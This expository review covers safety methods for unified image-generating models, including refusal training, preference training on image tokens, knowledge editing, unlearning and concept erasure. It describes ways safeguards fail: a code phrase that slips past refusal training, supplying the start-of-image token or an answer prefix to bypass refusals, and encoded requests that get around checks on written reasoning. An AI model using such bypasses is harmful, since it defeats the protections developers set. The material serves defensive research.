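People on some online forums use code words for harmful subjects, and a model trained on pictures from those forums could learn what the words mean. A developer who doesn't know the code words can't include them in refusal training. To simulate this, Aerni and colleagues chose the phrase "secondary balance units", which vaguely suggests feet and had fewer than ten Google results.

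The researchers trained Janus-Pro in two stages. In the first, the model learned from 50 photographs to draw feet in response to the phrase. For each photograph, they added 32 ordinary captioned pictures so that the model would not draw feet for everything. The second stage was the refusal training, in which some of the requests for feet were deliberately misspelled. This stage used no pictures, because each accepted request ended at the start-of-image token.

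Both stages changed only the backbone, so the same network that learned to refuse also learned the link between the phrase and the picture. If the refusal and the link had been in separate networks, it would not be surprising if one failed to affect the other.

Averaged over three training runs with different random seeds, the models refused 89 per cent of the requests that named feet, but only 24 per cent of those that used the code phrase. Two of the models never refused the code phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72 per cent of the time. Aerni and colleagues point out that a developer who had never heard of the phrase could not check whether a given run had produced a model that refused it.

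The test used only two requests for each wording ("A foot" and "A pair of feet", for example) and repeated each one 512 times. The rates are precise for those requests but might differ for others. Damage from fine-tuning probably doesn't explain the failure, since the models scored about as well as the original Janus-Pro on short tests of general knowledge and drawing.

### Drawing what the model cannot describe

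The model can refuse the code phrase only if it recognises, while still generating text, that the phrase means feet, but it learned that meaning by generating images. Aerni and colleagues argue that models often can't use knowledge gained this way when they generate text. They call the problem modal aphasia, after the language disorder.

The researchers first looked for this in ChatGPT-5 by asking it to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them in words. Another AI model wrote a checklist for each poster and graded both versions, and the researchers checked its work by hand. The drawings failed about 6 per cent of the checks, and the descriptions failed 45 per cent. ChatGPT-5 drew the poster for the second Harry Potter film almost perfectly, but its description put a wand in Harry's hand instead of a sword and added Dumbledore, Snape and Draco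 Malfoy, who aren't on the poster.

The checklists were somewhat unfair to the descriptions because they included an item for every character or object the model had invented in either version, and nearly all the inventions were in the descriptions. But the gap remains without those items. In one round of grading, the descriptions got 43 of the other 122 items wrong, while the drawings got 6 wrong. The implications for unified models are less clear because OpenAI has not disclosed how ChatGPT-5 makes pictures.

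The researchers therefore repeated the test on Janus-Pro and Harmon, again training only the backbone. They made 600 portraits of fictional people, gave each person a name, and taught the models to draw the right face for each name. The models usually drew the correct eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. They answered multiple-choice questions about the same features correctly only about a third as often, barely better than guessing.

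Another test used invented words for shapes, colours, patterns and positions. The models could draw combinations of these words that they had never seen together, so they had learned the visual meaning of each word rather than memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the correct corner about 97 per cent of the time, but did worse than chance when asked in text which corner a word referred to. Harmon's results are weaker evidence because it also struggled with trivial text questions.

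Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, found the same gap in three other models. They invented 350 facts, such as the number on the jersey of a fictional player called Arvenbrock. The training prompts asked for a picture of Arvenbrock's jersey without mentioning the number, so only the picture showed that it was 10. They then tested whether each model could draw the facts and whether it could state them. Random guessing would get about 16 per cent of the text answers right.

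| Model | How it generates pictures | Correct in pictures | Correct in text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAGEL | Noise removal, with separate weights for generation | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | Discrete image tokens | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | Pixels, without a separate image encoder | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Even GLM-Omni, which trains on text and image tokens with a single objective, did no better than chance when responding in text. A shared token framework evidently doesn't make a model's visual knowledge available when it writes.

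Li and colleagues tried to close the gap with extra training on half of the fictional people and objects. The training examples included answers in which the model drew a picture, looked at it and then replied. On the other half, text accuracy reached 17.1 per cent for BAGEL, 26.9 for GLM-Omni and 28.6 for SenseNova-U1, but all three still got every jersey number wrong. When the models could also draw a picture before answering in the test, GLM-Omni improved most, to 41.1 per cent. If a model can identify some subjects only after drawing them, it cannot use their identity to decide whether to refuse before it draws.

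All these tests require knowledge to transfer from images to text, and transfer may be easier in the other direction. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that language and visual understanding both improve image generation, while image generation does little to improve either. Those results concern abilities, not refusals, and researchers who edit facts in a model's text often find that its images don't change. Still, the code-word test depends on the weaker direction of transfer, so it may understate how well safety training in text transfers to images.

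### Would a text-only model have missed the code word?

A simpler explanation for the low refusal rate is that the model may have learned to refuse whenever it saw a word for feet. That rule would fit the refusal training examples perfectly, because every request the model had to decline mentioned feet or a recognisable variant, and the accepted requests came at random from an ordinary image dataset. A text-only chatbot with the same narrow training might also miss "secondary balance units", even if it knew what the phrase meant.

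Aerni and colleagues did not run a control that would separate the two explanations. They could have taught another copy of Janus-Pro the phrase using only text in which it plainly means feet, then applied the same refusal training. If that copy refused the phrase nearly as often as "feet", learning through pictures would be the likely cause of the original failure. If it still complied, the refusal training was probably too narrow, whatever the type of output.

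They could also have asked the models in writing what the phrase meant before teaching them to refuse. If the two models that never refused the phrase couldn't explain it but the third could, that would support modal aphasia, whereas three correct explanations would count against it. It would also help to test a model that had the refusal training but never learned the phrase, because the phrase is vaguely related to feet and the words themselves may have caused some of the third model's refusals.

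Modal aphasia remains a plausible explanation, because Janus-Pro had the same trouble with faces and abstract shapes. But those tests measured knowledge, and a model that knows what a phrase means may still not apply a refusal to it. The result is good evidence that refusal training can fail to cover an unfamiliar name for a subject, but only suggestive evidence that pictures were the reason it failed.

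Janus-Pro's standard image mode gives clearer evidence, because there the trained models still drew feet when the researchers used the ordinary word. Another AI model checked the pictures and counted only those that clearly showed feet. (The test also left out the system prompt that accompanied every refusal example, so it differed from the refusal test by slightly more than the supplied start-of-image token.)

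Attackers get past a text model's refusals in a similar way, by supplying the first words of a helpful answer and letting the model continue. This is an attack on a chatbot because a chatbot normally writes its own first word, but supplying the start of the output is the ordinary way to use this image generator.

### Preference training on image tokens

Preference training can directly change the tokens that make up a picture, so it tests whether the method transfers from language models. Each pair would consist of an unsafe picture and a harmless version of it, and training would make the harmless version more likely relative to the unsafe one.

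The most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses this loss:

L = −log σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so r(y) measures how much more likely the output has become since then. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the reference model. Before training, r(y⁺) and r(y⁻) are both zero, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69.

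The loss requires only a probability for each output. A token-based generator can calculate this for a picture as it does for a sentence, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens. In the earlier example, the picture v1, v1, v2, v3 had a probability of 0.112, with 0.4 for v3 in the last region. Suppose this is the preferred picture, and the rejected one differs only in that region, where it has v0 with a probability of 0.3. The rejected picture then has a probability of 0.084.

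If training raises the probability of v3 in the last region to 0.5 and lowers that of v0 to 0.2, the preferred picture's probability becomes 0.14 and the rejected picture's becomes 0.056. Then r(y⁺) = ln(0.14/0.112) ≈ 0.22 and r(y⁻) = ln(0.056/0.084) ≈ −0.41. With β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The developer only had to judge which complete picture was better, without labeling v0 as harmful.

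Real pairs are harder to learn from, because the two pictures usually differ in hundreds of tokens and the loss doesn't show which ones made the picture unsafe. The length of pictures also causes trouble, because small changes to each token add up. If training shifts the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the total for a 20-token text reply changes by 0.2, but the total for a 576-token Janus-Pro picture changes by 5.76.

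Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, ran into this problem with LlamaGen, which predicts image tokens with a language-model architecture but is not a unified model. One training run collapsed under the ordinary DPO loss, and they fixed it by averaging over tokens instead of summing. For images of equal size, this is equivalent to dividing β by the number of tokens, so with 576 tokens, a β of 0.1 becomes about 0.00017. The fix is therefore a much gentler setting of the same loss, not a new objective for images. The ordinary loss doesn't always fail. In their tests on artists' styles, a model trained with it still drew other styles well, although it removed the unwanted style less thoroughly.

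Averaging would matter more if a developer put text and pictures in the same preference pair. In a model with one stream of tokens, the preferred output could be a written refusal and the rejected output a picture. A ten-token refusal and a 576-token picture would have very unequal weight unless the loss corrected for length. This training could affect both whether the model starts an image and the image itself. Researchers can't test this idea on LlamaGen because it outputs only pictures.

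Diffusion models can't use the formula directly because they have no simple product of token probabilities. Many different sequences of noisy pictures can lead to the same final picture x₀, and its exact probability adds up all of them:

p(x₀ | x) = ∫ p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | x) dx₁ … dx_T

The variables x₁ to x_T are the noisy pictures along the way, and x without a number is still the prompt. Nobody can compute this integral for a large model, so researchers need a substitute for the likelihood. Wallace and colleagues introduced the usual one in 2023. They add known noise to each picture in the pair and measure how badly the model predicts it. If e is the squared error of the model in training and e_ref that of the frozen copy, the loss becomes

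L = −log σ(−βk[(e⁺ − e⁺_ref) − (e⁻ − e⁻_ref)])

where k is a weighting factor. Training now rewards the model for predicting noise better on the preferred picture and worse on the rejected one, relative to the copy. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes using this method on versions of Stable Diffusion 3 with 2 and 8 billion parameters. It made the pictures more attractive and improved the spelling in them.

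The right version of the loss therefore depends on how a unified model generates images. Janus-Pro can use the ordinary formula on its image tokens, as Emu3's developers did. BAGEL generates text as tokens but images by removing noise, so it would need the ordinary formula for text and the substitute for images.

### Safety results from preference training

Few researchers have used preference training to make token-based image generators safer, and the clearest results come from LlamaGen. Han and colleagues started with unsafe pictures. They used a vision-language model to describe each one and remove the unsafe parts from the description, then used LlamaGen to generate a picture from the cleaned description. Each training pair consisted of an unsafe picture and a safe one with otherwise roughly the same content. During training, they also deleted random words from the prompts so that the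 model would learn from the difference between the pictures rather than from particular words.

The test used 4,703 prompts from an existing collection of requests for inappropriate pictures, and a detector counted exposed body parts in the resulting images. It found 269 in the original model's images and 46 in the preference-trained model's, 83 per cent fewer. A model trained only to draw safe pictures in response to unsafe prompts produced 187.

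Another method, CRE, changes the model's activations during image generation, without retraining it. The detector's total with CRE was 47, almost the same as with preference training, but it found 34 exposed female breasts with CRE and 5 with preference training. The experiment shows that preference training can make token-based image generation safer, but that its advantage over the best alternative is modest.

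Many of the prompts were only implicitly sexual, so the model seems to have learned more than a list of forbidden words. This is encouraging because refusals in the code-word experiment depended heavily on the wording. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Han and colleagues did not teach LlamaGen a secret name for nudity and then test it. LlamaGen has no way to refuse, so the improvement must have come from the image tokens, and supplying a start-of-image token shouldn't undo it.

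Han and colleagues' method also worked without a shared token framework. On FLUX.1, a diffusion-type generator, it reduced the number of exposed body parts from 605 to 190, while the best of the four specialised methods in the comparison left 199. An earlier method, DUO, had already used DPO to make diffusion models safer. Each of its training pairs contained an unsafe picture and a copy from which an editing tool had removed the unsafe part. The pairs may matter more than whether the generator predicts tokens or removes noise.

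Developers now use preference training widely on image generators, but seldom in a way that tests safety. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 14 prominent models and could determine whether ten of them had been trained on human preferences. Developers reported no such training for the five released by May 2025, but reported it for all five released from August 2025 onwards. Most reward models used in this training score how attractive a picture is and how well it fits the prompt. Such training could make a generator less safe, since the unified models that followed complicated prompts best on Uni-SafeBench also tended to produce more harmful pictures.

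Reinforcement learning can make safety part of the reward used to train an image generator. It treats each step of noise removal as a decision and rewards sequences of steps that lead to a good picture. Most methods reward only the finished picture, which makes it hard to tell which step went wrong. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) also gives a reward during generation. A small network estimates from the unfinished picture whether the result will be unsafe, and a second network sets how strongly to push the next step away from unsafe content. The final reward includes scores for safety, visual appeal and fit to the prompt.

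Han and Lee report that this method works better than existing ones on both ordinary and adversarial prompts. However, the diffusion model itself stays frozen, so anyone who can run it without the added networks has the original generator. The method borrows reinforcement learning from text models but doesn't use any refusal behavior that a backbone may have learned.

The natural next experiment is to train a fully unified model on harmful requests for both text and images, and test both kinds of output. Meta's Chameleon was an early chance to do this because it uses tokens for both text and images throughout. In June 2024, Meta released versions with 7 and 34 billion parameters, which it described as safety-tuned (Meta, 2024). These accept text and images together but reply only in text, and Meta withheld the version that generates images.

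The company's announcement does not describe the examples used for safety tuning. Without the image generator, outside researchers could not test whether the tuning would have made Chameleon refuse to generate a harmful image, or changed the image once generation had started.

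## Experiments on editing and unlearning knowledge through text

Refusal training affects a whole class of requests, so the cause of an unsafe picture is hard to trace. Knowledge editing is easier to follow because it changes a single fact. A researcher uses text alone to change the fact in a model's weights, checks that the model now writes the new fact, and then asks for a picture that would show it. Because the edit involves no pictures, this tests whether the change transfers from text to images. If such edits transferred reliably, developers could remove dangerous knowledge from a language model and expect it to disappear from the pictures too.

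### Teaching a model that apples are blue

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on a large scale in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, using UniKE, a benchmark of 2,971 edits. Of these, 964 change a visible property of an object (colour, material, shape, size or pattern), and 2,007 change a relation, such as a person's occupation or a product's maker.

One edit changes the model's weights so that it completes the sentence "The color of the apple is" with "blue" instead of "red". The picture prompt then asks for an apple without mentioning either colour, so a blue apple almost certainly comes from the edit. A large vision-language model inspects the picture and passes it only if the apple is clearly blue. Harder versions of these tests place the object in a realistic setting, surround it with other things, or ask for something made from it, such as apple sauce. With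 these versions, the 2,971 edits yield 5,535 test cases.

The researchers used three editors from language-model research: MEMIT, PMET and AlphaEdit. Each calculates a small change to the weights in the middle layers, where language models appear to store many facts. UltraEdit, a related editor that Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *MoKus*, has a compact formula:

Δ = (HᵀH + I)⁻¹HᵀV

Each row of H is the vector that enters a layer when the model processes an edited sentence. V holds the desired changes in the layer's output, I is the identity matrix, which keeps the edit small, and Δ is the resulting change to the weights.

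Suppose there is one edited sentence, its vector is (3, 0), and the output should rise by 1. The formula changes the weights by 0.3 and 0, so the output rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If a request for a photo of an apple enters the same layer as (1, 3), the output rises by only 0.3. The weight change is permanent, but its effect on a new prompt depends on how closely that prompt resembles the edited sentence inside the model.

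The table shows the editor that produced the best pictures for each model when the model drew directly. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the model wrote about the subject before drawing it.

| Model and editor | New fact in text | New fact in picture | New fact in written reasoning | New fact in picture after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis-U1, PMET | 72.2% | 9.7% | 53.6% | 28.3% |
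| BLIP3o-4B, PMET | 76.3% | 18.5% | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| OmniGen2, AlphaEdit | 76.4% | 11.5% | 58.9% | 17.9% |

The highest text score in the study was about 92 per cent, for OmniGen2 on relation edits alone, but only 13 per cent of the corresponding pictures showed the new fact. When the models generated pictures directly, the best overall picture score for any combination of model and editor was 18.5 per cent.

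However, the text scores are generous because they count an edit as successful if the most likely next token is the first token of the new answer. Text success fell by roughly 70 per cent when the simplest sentence about an object was replaced with one that put it in a realistic setting, even though the new sentence still named both the object and the property. Much of the apparent gap between text and pictures may therefore arise because edits work less well on any wording other than the edited sentence.

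The written reasoning gives a fairer comparison, because the model has to write the new fact in its own words. Across models and editors, it did so in 44 to 62 per cent of cases, but only 12 to 28 per cent of the pictures that followed were correct. So wording explains some of the loss, and a good deal more of it occurs between the written reasoning and the picture.

Some failures may be due to poor drawing. Among the visible properties, edits to size worked best, while edits to shape worked worst, probably because the models draw precise geometry poorly. Among relations, a new occupation was easiest to show because a uniform or a tool can reveal it, whereas a picture seldom shows who created something. Asking the unedited models directly for a blue apple, a cube-shaped watermelon and so on would show how many of these pictures they could draw.

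### Where the edit gets weaker

All three UniKE models generate images with a diffusion network, so an edit can affect the image only through the conditioning pathway from the language model. Gao and colleagues argue that many edits are too weak or point in the wrong direction by the time they reach the diffusion network.

A small change in scores can completely change the text output. If "red" scores 5.0 and "blue" scores 4.9, adding 0.2 to "blue" makes it the most likely answer. The image generator receives the whole vector rather than the top-scoring word, and a slightly different vector may still produce a red apple if nearly every apple in the training pictures was red.

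The researchers gave each model the same picture prompt before and after editing and measured how far the language model's output vectors turned, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a right angle. With PMET, the average was 0.003 for Ovis-U1, 0.038 for OmniGen2 and 0.139 for BLIP3o-4B. The models' picture scores follow the same order, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

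Ovis-U1 also has a fixed projection that reduces 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before they reach the image generator. The projection keeps about a third of the edit's squared size, close to the 37.5 per cent expected for a random direction. It seems to shrink the edit about as much as everything else, although Gao and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck. In one measurement, the edit was 7.8 per cent as large as the overall signal before the projection, and in another it was 7.7 per cent as large at the image generator's input. This would mean that the edit was already weak when it reached the projection.

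BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 have no such projection, yet they still drew the old fact or something else wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. Removing a narrow projection would not be enough to make text edits reliable, because the image generator would also have to respond correctly to the change.

Shared weights also make AlphaEdit harder to apply. This method tries to preserve other knowledge by changing the weights only in directions the model barely uses. BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2 have fewer of these directions because the same layers process text and prepare the signal for pictures. Gao and colleagues had to loosen AlphaEdit's restriction for both models because the original version could prevent the edit from working and harm the output.

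### Stating the fact before drawing it

In the second test, the edited model recalled the relevant fact and described what it would look like. It then received this description with the original picture prompt. One edit changed the pattern on a peacock's plumage to "floral". Ovis-U1 wrote about flowers, leaves and vines, and then drew a peacock with floral markings.

Picture success improved overall for every combination of model and editor. The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, for Ovis-U1 with PMET, while BLIP3o-4B gained less than one point with the same editor. Ovis-U1 passes its full text to the image generator, so a longer description can greatly change the signal. BLIP3o-4B compresses any text into 64 vectors, which may explain why the description helped less.

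*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* reports a larger gain on the UniSandbox test. The researchers fine-tuned the language side of several models on profiles of invented people, such as Kaelorix, a blond boy who likes strawberries. They then asked for a picture of Kaelorix's favourite fruit, or for a portrait of the person who fitted a description. BAGEL succeeded on 6 per cent of these requests when it drew directly and on 44 per cent when it reasoned in text first. Nearly all the improvement came from requests that gave the name; when the request gave only the description, success rose from 0 to 15 per cent.

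For safety, this favours systems that describe a picture in text before drawing it. A model could then recognise a harmful request while it is still producing text, where its safety training is more likely to apply, and stop before drawing. BLIP3o-4B with AlphaEdit stated the new fact in 62 per cent of cases but drew it in only 17 per cent. That difference matters less if the text leads the system to stop, as it did in the version of BAGEL that learned to decline impossible edits.

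But reasoning can also help a model carry out a disguised request. Another UniSandbox task defines a code in the prompt, for example that A stands for 1 and 1 stands for a cat, and asks the model to draw the animal that A represents. BAGEL solved none of these puzzles without written reasoning, but with it solved 75 per cent of one-step codes and 46 per cent of three-step codes. If the code stood for something harmful, the same reasoning would enable the model to recognise the request, but also to carry it out. Whether the model refused would depend on the rest of its training.

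BAGEL can also learn to solve puzzles without writing out its reasoning. The researchers had it solve puzzles in writing, kept the pictures it judged correct, and fine-tuned it on the prompts and pictures without the reasoning. After three rounds of increasing difficulty, it solved 64 per cent of one-step codes and 27 per cent of three-step codes without writing anything first. A safety check that relies on the model's written reasoning would not work in those cases.

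### Why some text edits do reach the picture

Zhu and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion with Qwen-Image, which also has a separate diffusion decoder. In one example, they edited the model to answer "guitar" when asked "What is the favorite instrument of Ludwig van Beethoven?" When asked to draw "the favorite instrument of Ludwig van Beethoven", the original model drew Beethoven and the edited model drew a guitar.

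This test is easier than the blue apple because the picture prompt repeats nearly all of the edited question, so the edit should have close to its full effect, as in the earlier example with vectors. The edit also has no familiar picture of Beethoven's favourite instrument to override, whereas the model has probably trained on many red apples. Zhu and colleagues edited layers 18 to 26 of the language model, while Gao and colleagues edited layers between 4 and 10. Editing later layers may help the change survive until it reaches the image generator, but neither study isolates that effect.

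The main benchmark in *MoKus* is slightly different because the text edit only has to lead the image generator to an object it has already learned to draw. The generator first learns the object, such as a toy, from photographs paired with a rare word. The edit then links a phrase such as "my favorite toy" to that word. The resulting pictures scored 0.867 for resemblance to the real objects.

It is hard to tell how much of that score came from the text edit. The resemblance score stayed at about 0.867 when the researchers reduced the edit's scaling factor from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which by their formula makes the edit a thousand times smaller. The image generator had already trained on the objects, so it might have drawn similar ones without the edit. A run without the edit would settle the question. Better evidence comes from prompts that require general knowledge, where editing facts into the language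 model raised the overall score from 0.81 to 1.33.

UniSandbox also includes Qwen-Image, which drew the right thing only 8 per cent of the time. Much of the disagreement may come from how the researchers changed the model. UniSandbox uses fine-tuning, which spreads changes more widely than a targeted edit. When Zhu and colleagues tried fine-tuning on their own benchmark, resemblance fell to 0.582 and the pictures followed the prompts less well. They attribute this to a shift in the language model's output, which no longer matched what the image generator had learned to use.

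That explanation does not apply to BAGEL. BAGEL generated the right image far more often after reasoning in text, so it must have learned many of the new facts and still been able to depict them. It failed to use those facts when it generated images directly.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, also found little transfer. Their benchmark, GapEval, has 646 questions that a model can answer in text or with a picture. BAGEL answered 88 per cent of the world-knowledge questions correctly in text and 59 per cent with pictures. Facts from the original training therefore appear in pictures much more often than newly edited facts. This doesn't prove that the original facts transferred from text to pictures, because BAGEL could have learned them separately from captioned pictures.

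In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BAGEL, OmniGen2 and Show-o on about 100 new or altered associations. One edit taught a model to identify a microwave oven as a rice cooker. After this training, the models gave the new answers about pictures, but the images they generated hardly changed. Training them to draw the new associations had little effect on their answers.

The result is weaker evidence about text edits than it may appear, because the training used pictures as input and did not change a fact through text alone. It's also unclear what the model should draw afterwards. Someone who learned to call microwaves rice cookers would not necessarily draw a rice cooker when asked for a microwave.

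| Test | Models | Change to the language side | Pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniKE | Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B, OmniGen2 | Many weight edits in sequence | 7–19% show the new fact |
| MoKus | Qwen-Image | A few weight edits per object | Examples show the new answer |
| UniSandbox | BLIP3o, Qwen-Image, BAGEL, Janus-Pro | Fine-tuning on invented people | 4–16% correct |
| GapEval | BAGEL, OmniGen2, Show-o | Fine-tuning on relabelled pictures | Little change |

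The experiments also differ in the number of edits. UniKE applies edits one after another to the same model, so later edits can interfere with earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues link at most five phrases to each object. Running the MoKus editor on UniKE's neutral prompts, first with one edit and then with thousands, would show which of these differences matters most.

### Unlearning across text and image inputs

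Unlearning transfers much better when the model always responds in text. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained three vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS) to stop giving harmful answers to one kind of input, either text or pictures. They then tested each model on the other kind.

Their training loss adds a refusal term to the usual forget and retain terms:

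L = −0.5 · L_harmful + L_refusal + L_normal

The middle term teaches the model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal. The method therefore combines unlearning with refusal training, so the model may still have the underlying knowledge even when the method succeeds.

After LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP were trained on text, a safety classifier rated fewer than 0.5 per cent of each model's responses to harmful picture requests as unsafe. When the models were trained on pictures instead, the classifier still rated 13.9 per cent of LLaVA's responses to harmful text as unsafe, down from 36.1 per cent before training. The rate fell from 31.9 to 9.7 per cent for IDEFICS and from 15.3 to 2.8 per cent for InstructBLIP. The true rates are probably higher, since the classifier missed 74 per cent of the post-training responses that human annotators judged unsafe.

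Changing the appearance of the picture requests brought back many of the suppressed answers. Balaji and colleagues conclude that the training had changed the models' responses without erasing much of their knowledge. Concentrating the training on the parts of the network that most affected both kinds of input reduced LLaVA's rate for harmful text from 13.9 to 1.4 per cent.

Only training the language model produced any transfer between text and image inputs. Training the vision encoder alone, or the component that connects it to the language model alone, had no effect on harmful text requests. This makes sense because the same language model writes the answer whether the request is text or a picture.

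A unified model generates pictures as well as text, and a change to its written answers may not affect the pictures. In LLaVA, text unlearning reduced the rate of harmful responses to input pictures from 86 to 1 per cent, while the internal signals for those pictures stayed almost the same, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. The researchers think the change happened near the point where the model chooses its words. In a unified model, a change there could leave the signals that guide the pictures it generates largely untouched.

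### What shared weights change

Training on images also transfers unevenly to text answers, as with the invented jersey numbers, but a model's ability to draw a fact is still connected to its ability to answer questions about it. After Li and colleagues trained SenseNova-U1 on examples that combined drawing and answering, it correctly answered 44 per cent of questions about facts it could draw, compared with 8 per cent for facts it could not.

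The text accuracy of GLM-Omni, which draws with image tokens, fell from 26.9 to 13.7 per cent when the researchers kept those combined examples but stopped training the model to produce the pictures in them. Training a model to produce both outputs together may therefore do more to connect them than a shared format does. The same approach could help carry unlearning from text to pictures, using examples in which the model both describes and withholds the unwanted content.

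How much image generation and image understanding affect each other also depends on the architecture. A separate team, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), trained four unified models on a series of new tasks in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*. Learning to draw specific people or objects lowered scores on questions about pictures by 3.6 points in Chameleon, which shares all its weights, and hardly at all in Janus-Pro and BAGEL. Training on questions lowered a quality score for Chameleon's drawings of those subjects by 16.5 points and left BAGEL's nearly unchanged. Learning to draw updated only BAGEL's image-generation weights, so it could not have affected the model's answers.

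Sharing weights between text and image generation lets training on one affect the other, but in this experiment the effect was mostly damage. An unlearning method could make a model draw worse in general without removing the dangerous content, and a benchmark might score the result as safer. The models also lost abilities added after their original training much more easily than earlier abilities. As they learned 19 subjects in turn, a quality score for pictures of the first subject fell by 84 to 90 per cent, while their general drawing ability changed little. Safety training also comes late in a model's development, so later training might similarly weaken it, although this study did not test that.

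### Replacing a fact and removing an ability

Even perfect scores on UniKE would show only that a model's new default had carried over to the images it generates. A model that draws blue apples by default can still draw a red one on request, whereas most safety unlearning has the harder aim of stopping the model from producing something however the user words the request.

Zhu and colleagues come closest to testing removal. They edited the information about Taylor Swift's appearance, including her hair colour, in Qwen-Image's language model, and Qwen-Image then failed to draw a recognisable picture of her from her name. But this is a single example, and the edit works by giving her name false associations. The image generator's weights did not change, so a detailed description of her face might still produce a likeness.

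There is also little evidence on models that draw by predicting image tokens, where text changes might be expected to carry over most easily. UniKE and MoKus include no such models. GapEval includes Show-o, which fills in masked image tokens, and its drawings changed little after training on the understanding side. Janus-Pro, which predicts image tokens one at a time, scored 4 per cent in UniSandbox, the lowest of the four models. The same backbone learned the invented profiles and predicts the image tokens, yet the model could seldom draw what it had learned. As with Qwen-Image, fine-tuning may have caused some of the failures, and a targeted edit might do better.

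A direct test would apply a text unlearning method such as RMU to the backbone of Janus-Pro or Liquid, using only text about a harmful subject. Researchers would then request pictures of that subject by name, by description and with the start-of-image token already in place, and check that the quality of harmless pictures had not dropped. They would also need to apply unlearning directly to image tokens of the subject in a second copy of the model, to measure how much less protection the text-only method provides.

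## Concept erasure in image generators that predict tokens

Developers can apply unlearning directly to pictures instead of relying on text edits. But researchers developed most of these concept-erasure methods on diffusion models, which predict noise rather than tokens.

### Training a diffusion model away from a concept

One way to prevent a model from generating unsafe pictures is to remove such pictures from its training data. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) report in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* that this took 150,000 GPU-hours for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On 4,703 test prompts, version 2.0 still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

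Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and 1,000 short training steps. It aims to change the probability of each picture x as follows:

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) / p_old(c | x)^η

Here c is the unwanted concept, p_old(c | x) is the original model's probability that x shows it, and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose one picture has a 90 per cent chance of showing the concept and another has a 10 per cent chance. With η = 1, erasure divides the ratio of the first picture's probability to the second's by nine.

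A diffusion model doesn't output these probabilities, but its noise predictions indicate how to change an unfinished picture to make it more probable. Gandikota and colleagues therefore rewrite the rule as a target for the noise prediction:

target = ε_old(x_t) − η[ε_old(x_t, c) − ε_old(x_t)]

In this formula, x_t is the unfinished picture at stage t. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise twice, once with the concept's name as the prompt, ε_old(x_t, c), and once with no prompt, ε_old(x_t). The difference in brackets is what the name contributes, and the minus sign reverses it. This is classifier-free guidance with a negative strength. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared error between the trained model's prediction and the target, averaged over many unfinished pictures:

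L = ‖ε_new(x_t, c) − target‖²

Suppose that, for one number in the picture, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "Van Gogh". With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. After training, the prompt moves the picture away from Van Gogh's style as strongly as it used to move the picture towards that style. ESD needs no collection of pictures because the model generates the unfinished pictures used for training.

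The effect depends on which weights the developer trains. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt influences the picture, so it removes Van Gogh's style mainly when the prompt names him. ESD-u, which changes the other layers, suits nudity better because a picture can contain nudity that the prompt didn't request. However, using ESD-u to erase Van Gogh's style also altered other artists' styles.

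ESD is still a common baseline, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), but a method can be hard to move even between diffusion models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a study of offensive words inside generated pictures, describes ESD as incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model removes noise differently.

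### From noise to token probabilities

A token-based generator outputs probabilities, so the erasure rule applies to it more directly. Shakibania and colleagues, whose method is called Obliviate, apply the ESD formula to the model's raw scores for each image code. In terms of probabilities, the target for code v at one position is

p_target(v) ∝ p_u(v) × [p_u(v) / p_c(v)]^η

where p_c is the frozen model's probability with the concept's name in the prompt and p_u is its probability with an empty prompt.

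In the earlier toy codebook, suppose a developer wants to erase foliage. Asked for foliage, the frozen model gives 0.75 to v2 (dark foliage), 0.10 each to v0 (night sky) and v3 (gravel), and 0.05 to v1 (pale sky). With an empty prompt, it gives 0.25 to each. If η = 1, the target gives about 0.03 to foliage, 0.48 to pale sky and 0.24 to each of the others. If η = 2, foliage falls to 0.003, but pale sky rises to 0.66, so stronger erasure also pushes the picture towards whatever the concept resembles least. (In a real model, the formula lowers whichever codes the word had made more likely at that position.)

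Another problem is that ESD relies on making both of its predictions from the same unfinished picture. If a token model draws one picture with the prompt and another without it, the two soon contain different tokens, and the difference between the predictions no longer isolates the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues trained Liquid this way to forget Coca-Cola, its pictures broke down before the brand disappeared.

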